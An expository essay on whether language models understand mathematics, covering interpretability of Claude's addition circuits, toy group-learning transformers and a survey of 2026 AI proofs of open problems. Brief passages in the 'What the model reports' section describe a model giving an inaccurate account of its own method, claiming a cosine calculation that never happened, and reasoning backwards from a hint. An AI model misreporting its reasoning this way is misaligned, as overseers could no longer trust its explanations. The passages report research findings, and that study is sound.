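Anthropic's researchers traced how a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Single neurons in such a model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a second network to imitate Claude using units called features, which are easier to interpret. They then traced how the features influence one another.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum, and another finds its last digit. On the first, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. On the second, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

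The researchers tested this by suppressing the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The answer stayed about the right size while its last digit changed, as expected if the paths are separate. The new last digit matches 9 + 9, but this may be a coincidence, since suppressing the features for 9 gave 91 rather than 92, which would have matched 6 + 6.

The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no plus sign. In a list of references, it helped predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A cue tied to the layout of school arithmetic would not have been active there, so this part of the model's addition is a general component that it uses in different contexts.

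### Do the findings conflict?

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The first argues that the models do not use an algorithm, while the second describes one that they use. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) treats the two papers as opposing positions.

Much of the difference between the two studies is in how they describe the computation. Nikankin and colleagues started from what single neurons respond to, and Kantamneni and Tegmark from how the models represent numbers. A neuron that takes input from the circle with 10 steps and is active only above some threshold will respond to sums with a certain last digit. One that takes input from the circle with 100 steps will respond to a range of sums. Nikankin and colleagues would call both neurons heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would call both parts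 of their algorithm. Claude's two paths can also be described either way.

Circular representations of numbers seem to explain a large part of how Claude and GPT-J add small numbers, but not all of it. Some of Claude's features respond to answers that begin with particular digits, such as 9, and simple waves describe these features poorly. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's most important neurons with formulas based on a helix, the model kept only about 75% of its performance.

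Models also seem to differ in how they handle carrying. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds largely separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, and suggests that some other mechanism handles carries. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), which studies sums of several numbers, the activations cluster by the digit the model is about to write. Errors are common between clusters, where the activations do not clearly favour one digit. Within each cluster, the activations are sorted by the carry from the column to the right. By contrast, nobody reported a carry in Claude's circuit for 36 + 59.

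### When heuristics amount to an algorithm

Two rough rules can together give an exact answer. Numbers with the same last digit are at least 10 apart, so if an estimate of a sum is off by less than 5, only one number that close to it has the right last digit. With an estimate of 92 and a last digit of 5, the answer must be 95, since 85 is 7 away. A solver who always estimates this well and gets the last digit right will never make a mistake. This method should count as an algorithm even though it differs from the one taught in school, which also relies on memorised facts about single digits.

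Errors may not show which method a solver used. If the estimate for 36 + 59 were 89 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also the answer a pupil gets by adding in columns and forgetting the carry.

Adding in columns works for numbers of any length, but the estimate gets harder as the numbers grow. It has to be within 5 of the true sum, which for seven-digit numbers means an error of less than about one part in a million. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 also doesn't help with answers between 1,150 and 1,180, so each new range would need new neurons. This might explain why GPT-3 learned to multiply numbers of certain sizes but failed on larger ones, though nobody traced its circuits.

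A set of heuristics that covers every case in a range is a correct procedure for that range, but it may not work outside it. Using such a set is also much more than recalling answers, since the models Nikankin studied solved each problem by combining stored rules that each apply to many sums.

Finding an exact algorithm would not settle whether a model understands addition either. Nanda's network has one, but it cannot add modulo 112, recognise addition in a story or find someone else's mistake. On the ability account, it understands very little. Claude's circuit is less tidy, but its ability is broader because it works in arithmetic, tables and reference lists.

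### What the model reports

When the researchers asked Claude how it had found 95, it answered that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The circuit they found does not use this method. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own internal method for doing it.

People also misreport how they calculate. In a 1998 experiment by the psychologists Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern, schoolchildren solved problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. Many answered so fast that they must have noticed that the fives cancel, but said they had added and then subtracted. A wrong report like this shows that a solver lacks insight into its own processing, but doesn't show that it fails to understand addition.

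Claude's explanation correctly describes a method that works, and Claude could carry the 1 if it wrote out a longer sum column by column. But the mismatch matters for tests that rely on explanations, because a model's account of how it solved a problem may show that it knows a method, but not that it used the method.

A chain of thought, unlike an explanation given afterwards, can help the model reach its answer, but it only sometimes matches the model's internal computation. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the step the model had written down, finding the square root of 64. When the problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no trace of any calculation. When given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and chose steps that would lead to it.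 *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reviews studies with similarly mixed findings.

This matters less than it might seem for a proof, because readers judge whether the argument holds, and mathematicians seldom write up a proof in the order they found it. But a tester who wants to know whether the model relied on a particular step can't find out just by reading the proof.

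### Groups written in meaningless symbols

To study mathematics more abstract than addition, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (*In-Context Algebra*, 2025) trained small transformers on lists of facts about finite groups, such as "kb = i" and "dc = c". The letters stood for different elements in every list, so the network could not memorize what a particular letter meant. It had to work out the structure from the facts in the list, as Bender and Koller's octopus would have to.

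The main network did almost perfectly on eight-element groups it had not seen in training. The researchers then built lists in which only one rule gave the answer. The table shows the accuracy with 50 facts and with 100.

| Rule needed | 50 facts | 100 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the same fact | 100% | 100% |
| Copy the fact with the order reversed | 98% | 99% |
| Recognise the identity element | 99% | 100% |
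| Rule out answers that other facts exclude | 97% | 92% |
| Chain facts together by associativity | 60.2% | 56.5% |

The fourth rule works because in a group, if *xb* = *g* and *y* is not *b*, then *xy* cannot be *g*. The network learned this from examples alone. It did not represent the letters as points on a circle, because their meanings were not fixed and so their positions could not be either.

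The network was much weaker at associativity, which is part of the definition of a group. One of its successes, answering *ab* by copying the answer to *ba*, also relies on something like template matching. This method is reliable only in groups where *ab* always equals *ba*, which was not true of every group in training. Patching showed that a single attention head did most of the copying. That head raised the score of whatever answer it found more than 97% of the time, even where the order mattered and the answer was wrong.

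*Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) reports less success with networks that learned the operation of a single group. These networks did not reliably learn that the order of elements does not matter, and the researchers found no sign that they treated the identity element as special. The concept of an identity is useful to a network when the symbols change with every list, but unnecessary when the group is always the same. What a network learns about groups seems to depend heavily on what its training requires.

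### Word problems and written solutions

Research on full-size models has gone a little beyond sums. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied word problems of one or two steps. In Llama 3 8B, the choice of operation appeared around layers 13 and 14, the numbers appeared in the next two layers, and the calculation began at about layer 18. The researchers then patched activations from a problem whose answer was *x* − *y* into a problem that called for 5 + 3, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 2. This showed that the model had represented subtraction in a form that did not depend on the story or on particular numbers, and could combine it with numbers from another problem.

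They also tested setting up a problem separately from calculating the answer. For four models, a chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 62.8 points on full problems and 58.7 on bare calculations, but by only 6.7 when the model had to give a formula in letters. They suggest that some of the losses on altered problems, such as those in *GSM-Symbolic*, come from arithmetic errors rather than a failure to grasp the problem. But the models also had trouble grasping the problems, and Llama 3 8B got only 45.7% of the formulas right.

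For longer solutions, the evidence mostly shows what the activations contain rather than what they do. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) compares three versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them a reasoning model, and finds that the activations before each step of a solution fall into separate regions, though this could partly reflect where each step comes in the text. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) is more relevant to understanding. It groups written solutions by which activations mattered most, and finds that solutions with a similar approach group together more than solutions on the same topic. One would expect this of a model that recognises when the same idea works in algebra and in geometry, but also of a model with a stock of templates, since a template is an approach too. Two language models labelled the approaches, and the study did not identify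 circuits.

None of this explains how a model finds the central idea of a proof. The well-understood circuits come from toy networks or models released by early 2025, and they cover problems that take a line or two. Even on short prompts, Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of the computation, and a person needed several hours to understand what it captured for a prompt of a few dozen words. Nobody appears to have traced the computation of a late-2026 model through a full proof. A useful experiment would be to find where a model represents an assumption, such as that *p* is prime, and remove that representation halfway through a proof. If the model represents which steps need the assumption, the removal should change those steps but not the others.

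## What AI proofs of open problems show

Contamination complicates almost every test of whether models understand mathematics, but a proof that nobody had written cannot have been in a model's training data. In 2026 AI systems settled dozens of open problems, some of which mathematicians had tried to solve for decades, and these results are hard to explain if models only match patterns.

### What AI has solved

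djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the six months to early December 2026, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) pointed out that progress in mathematics is difficult to measure, and an often-mentioned problem is not necessarily hard. But a rise from at most four a year to 32 in six months is too large for the choice of list to explain.

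Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This does not support the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a program can look for and check one at a time, whereas a general proof has to cover every case. Leech and colleagues found a similar share in the papers that OpenAI released in October, where 78 of 372 results (21%) were counterexamples, though the two samples probably overlap.

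The term "counterexample" can also mislead. A single number would disprove the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture about unit distances is an infinite family of arrangements of points, which needs a proof like any other theorem.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance 1, which gives about 2*n* pairs. Sums of two squares lead to a better grid. Since

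65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7²

each point has 16 others at distance √65, reached by steps such as (1, 8) and (−4, 7). If you shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, about 8*n* pairs are one unit apart. The number 1,105 is a sum of two squares in more ways and gives about 16*n*.

With well-chosen numbers and ever larger grids, the number of pairs per point grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed positive power of *n*, even *n*^0.01. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement makes it grow as fast as a fixed positive power of *n*. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the model found an infinite family of arrangements with *n*^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed positive δ, so the number of pairs per point grows like *n*^δ.

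The construction uses class field towers, which are sequences of number systems, each built from the one before. The grid already depends on number theory, because its steps (1, 8) and (4, 7) correspond to 1 + 8*i* and 4 + 7*i*, which both have norm 65. TensorFeed therefore exaggerates slightly when it describes the construction as joining two fields that rarely interact. But nobody had turned class field towers into a counterexample in the 80 years since Erdős asked the question.

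People chose the problems and had already developed the number theory used in the proof, but they contributed little once the model started work. OpenAI ran a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős problems. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the company had not tailored the model to this problem or to searching through proof strategies. Nine outside mathematicians then verified the proof, The Decoder reported in May 2026.

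### The Jacobian counterexample

A polynomial map sends each point to a new one whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. An example is

*F*(*x*, *y*) = (*x* + *y*², *y*)

The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches areas or volumes near each point. For *F* it is 1 × 1 − 2*y* × 0 = 1 everywhere. You can undo *F* by subtracting *y*² from the first coordinate, and the inverse, (*x* − *y*², *y*), is also a polynomial map. The Jacobian conjecture stated that a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse whenever its determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere.

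In July, Alpöge, who later released the Riemann proof, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture is false, as Monash Lens recounts. Alpöge had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a map in three variables that meets the conjecture's condition but has no inverse. Anyone can check such a map by computing a 3×3 determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place.

The mathematician Terence Tao analysed the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) and noted that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force. A map made of three polynomials in three variables, each of degree at most 4, has 105 coefficients, 35 per polynomial. Even if every coefficient had to be −1, 0 or 1, a brute-force search would have about 10⁵⁰ maps to try.

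Something must have narrowed the search, but the map came without an explanation. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen later showed in *Jacobian Conjecture* that a few simple properties account for which terms occur in the map, but they could not explain the coefficients. Fable may have chosen the form of the map for a reason and then solved for the coefficients, or it may have used a lot of trial and error within that form.

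It is also unclear how much humans contributed. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result in the proof checker Isabelle. It reports that Alpöge's announcement credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. Those credits don't establish how many attempts Fable made or how many hints it received. The map is also a short object that a computer can check in moments, which is the kind of result a good search would produce, so it is weaker evidence of understanding than a long proof would be.

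### The Unique Games proof

In a unique game, you give each of many variables one of *k* values. Rules link pairs of variables, and each rule fixes the value of one variable once you know the other. With the values 0, 1 and 2, and keeping remainders after division by 3, the rules might be

*b* = *a* + 1,  *c* = *b* + 1,  *a* = *c* + 1

All three hold if *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 2. If the last rule were *a* = *c* + 2, at most two of them could hold at once.

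When some choice of values satisfies every rule, you can find one easily by trying each value for one variable and following the rules from there. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about games in which the best choice satisfies nearly all the rules, say 99%. It states that, if *k* is large enough, telling these games apart from those where no choice satisfies even 1% is NP-hard. That means a fast method for this task would give fast methods for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Unless such fast methods exist, the conjecture implies that many standard approximation methods are the best possible.

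OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, with a Lean certificate. That night Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, wrote to her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" (quoted in Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

A code in this field represents each value by a long string of bits, so that a test can check whether the string is valid by reading a few bits. The best-known one, the long code, records the answer to every yes-or-no question about the value. With three possible values, there are 2³ = 8 such questions. A noise test compares bits at positions that differ by small random changes. Moshkovitz wrote that the model's code differed from both the long code and the later short code, and called it "alien craziness".

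This is the best evidence in any of these cases that a model did more than assemble known parts, because an expert who knew the usual parts did not recognise the central one. But Moshkovitz had only just received the paper, and a construction that seems strange at first can turn out to be a familiar one. She also suspected that a proof with a more natural code might exist, and complained that the paper cited earlier work without discussing how it got around known impossibility results. The Lean certificate is evidence that the argument works despite that omission.

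OpenAI attributes almost all of its October results to a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). If that was true of this proof, people supplied the question and decades of earlier theory, and the model worked out the rest of the proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

People contributed much more to the Riemann proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta Magazine's Konstantin Kakaes contrasted OpenAI's single prompts with the months of repeated, expert-guided work that Alpöge, a number theorist, did with Claude. Only a four-page note and the Lean code came out on 20 November (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Neither can show which ideas were Alpöge's and which were Claude's.

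The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in certain sequences (such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ...). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked all 175,187 files. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that a separately written checker accepted the 1,484,729 declarations behind them.

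Within two days of the release, Rubinstein had also drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which puts an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes. The guide reduces this inequality to thirteen statements in classical terms but does not prove it, because those statements still need readable proofs. So the proof has a recognisable plan, though nobody has yet worked through it.

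This is the most famous of the four results, and it shows what an expert and a model can do together. It is the weakest evidence of what a model can do alone. The unit distance and October proofs are better evidence of that.

### Were the solutions really new?

A model's solution to a supposedly open problem rules out recall only if nobody had already solved the problem. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, then deleted the post when it emerged that the model had found them in existing papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who keeps a website of Erdős problems, marked 111 of them as solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Some had been solved years earlier, according to Quanta Magazine (2026).

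A forgotten proof is plausible for an obscure Erdős problem but not for the Riemann hypothesis or the Unique Games Conjecture. A few of OpenAI's 372 results could still turn out to have older solutions.

A model can also recall an idea without recalling a whole proof. In August OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its model Astra. Experts who studied the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI had announced that there had been no progress on the main result of these problems for at least ten years. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people prepared the manuscripts with the model, so the missing citations can't be blamed on the model alone. But because those ideas came from earlier papers, the model contributed less than it first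 appeared.

### Recombining known ideas

Much of the new work does apply old techniques to new problems. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the October papers. It replaces a curved space with a different kind of object, built with tools from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended that work in a later paper. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer writes that the technique and both papers appear in OpenAI's "deeply creative solutions" of two problems that "could not be farther apart".

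Another October paper gives a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, which places all the important zeros of the zeta function on the line with real part 1/2. The paper proves that none has a real part above 7/8. Nobody had excluded a strip of any fixed width before. Leech and colleagues note that the paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

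Whether this counts as pattern matching depends on the definition. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as swapping fragments that have given the same results in shared contexts. A model could have learned one such swap from examples in Sauer's papers. But a swap that worked in one field may fail in another, so using it requires checking that its conditions hold. Template matching skips this check, so it would produce a correct proof only when the template happened to fit. That might happen once or twice in a long argument, but it is unlikely at every step.

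A result that went against expert opinion is also hard to attribute to imitation. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007 whether a quantum computer could carry out any operation on its qubits efficiently if given the right source of yes-or-no answers. Most researchers expected the answer to be no, but OpenAI's model proved that it is yes. A system that followed the prevailing view in its training text would more likely have tried to prove the opposite.

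### Search and selection

The cost of the October results is evidence against the idea that the models try a vast number of combinations and keep those that a checker accepts. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical result took between 1 and 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000 of computing. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems. OpenAI got results on 372 of them. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total comes to about $1,100 to $11,000 per result.

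Twenty million tokens is enough for about 400 drafts of a 60-page paper, at roughly 50,000 tokens each. If a proof required 100 choices with ten plausible options each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ combinations, so a search of 400 drafts could succeed only if the model were very good at guessing which options would work. The partial result on the Riemann hypothesis is an exception, because OpenAI departed from its standard procedure and probably used far more tokens.

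The proof checker Lean can't account for most of these results either. For the August results, the model wrote the Lean code after it had found the arguments and people had helped write them up. Only 42% of the October results had a complete Lean certificate. Lean may have played a larger part in the model's training, and it may have been essential to the Riemann proof, because the written versions were far too long to check by hand.

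Selection also makes the results look more impressive, because people hear about the successes and not the failures. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* criticized OpenAI for not disclosing how many problems the model had failed to solve when it announced its August results. A commentator on Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems it tried. The October success rate was about 9%. These rates matter for judging how reliable the model is, but they do little to explain its successes, since a solver can guess a numerical answer but not a long proof.

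Some evidence suggests that the successes were not flukes of a single run. Alpöge said that the public version of Claude Fable reproduced about half of the August results within a day, with a generic prompt and no internet access. But nobody has published a controlled comparison, and knowing that a problem has a solution within reach makes it easier to solve.

### Withdrawn and revised papers

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October and withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript. The other two depended on the faulty construction. Grossman's *Mathslopapocalypse* (2026) notes that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts.

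Within a day, people had found faults in 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. Aaronson wrote at the time that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs, so the true error rate among the uncertified papers could be much higher. A mistake in one result can also undermine others that rely on it. For example, OpenAI's answer to the famous question of whether any algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release.

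A sign error is not evidence that the model lacked a concept. People, too, publish flawed attempts at famous problems. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours, according to Torres.

### Concepts and theories

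Besides settling conjectures, mathematicians invent definitions, notice which questions are worth asking and organise results into theories. The mathematician Najib Idrissi reported that AI's work was poorly explained and built little theory. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper impossible to read without AI help, and its citations often irrelevant. To learn exactly what the new code's test guaranteed, she had to ask Astra, which pieced the answer together from claims scattered across the paper.

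Other readers were more positive, and Hadari and Koberda found sophisticated explanations in many of the October papers. The quality of the writing probably varies from paper to paper. Poor writing is also weak evidence of a lack of understanding, because some excellent mathematicians write badly. But when Moshkovitz asked Astra for the main properties of the construction, it gathered them, which should have been hard for a system that had only stitched together plausible text.

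There is less evidence about theory-building. The model behind the October papers invented at least one new code and one new sieve, which are both concepts of a kind. Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in the release already cite the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, and so does a later paper from outside it. This shows that people and models can build on a new theorem. It takes longer to tell whether a new definition is valuable, because mathematicians have to find it useful for problems other than the one that prompted it.

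The way developers have used the models may also hide an ability to build theories. OpenAI gave its model a list of questions that people had already formulated, and a model gets no credit on such a list for posing a better question. A proof can be easy once the preliminaries are right, as Bessis found with one of his theorems, and a count of solved problems wouldn't measure the work of finding those preliminaries. Nobody appears to have reported a case where a model proposed a new theory unprompted and mathematicians then adopted it. Most of these results are only weeks or months old, though, so it is too early to conclude that models can't do this.

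### Do mathematicians do anything different?

If recombining known techniques shows a lack of understanding, then most mathematicians lack understanding too. Sauer's comment on the October papers began with the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and apply them again and again. People don't generally call Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof of Fermat's Last Theorem pattern matching, though it relied on decades of other people's work on elliptic curves and modular forms.

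In such work, people value recognizing that a technique applies where nobody expected it to, and then adapting it until it fits. The October papers that used Sauer's trick show both, judging by his reaction. Any difference between the model and a mathematician must lie in how each finds a proof. A mathematician usually has some idea why a technique should work before spending a month on it. A model might have an equivalent, or it might try many techniques and discard those that lead nowhere. OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results, so outsiders can't tell which is more common.

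A model also has the advantage of breadth. It was trained on papers from every field, while a specialist in geometry may never have heard of class field towers. That could explain why the connection was available to the model, but not how the model turned it into a proof.

### The prover that fails an easy variant

If the system that proved the Unique Games Conjecture said that the least value of *x* + 1/*x* for *x* ≥ 2 was 2 instead of 5/2, some people would conclude that it had never understood mathematics. Such a case may actually occur, since the mathematician Daniel Litt suggested in an interview with Epoch AI that AI's mathematical abilities could remain uneven for a long time. GPT-5.5 was already uneven in a similar way in the spring, when it wrote nearly perfect olympiad proofs but also claimed to prove some false statements.

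A single wrong answer is weak evidence of a lack of understanding. According to a well-known story, the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck was once asked for a specific prime number and suggested 57, which is 3 × 19. Nobody takes this as a sign that he didn't understand primes, because he would have seen the mistake at once if he had checked.

Repeated failure would matter more. If the system answered 2 every time, even after someone told it to check whether *x* could be 1, it would lack an ability that, on the ability account, is part of understanding inequalities. Its understanding of other topics would have to be judged separately. The proof would still count as evidence, because somebody or something had to get thousands of conditions right in it.

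However, a system that respects conditions only when Lean rejects its mistakes may be relying on Lean for part of the understanding. To help settle this, researchers could ask the system, without access to Lean, which steps of its own proof need a given assumption. Outsiders could not run this test on the model behind the October proofs when the proofs came out, because OpenAI had not released the model.
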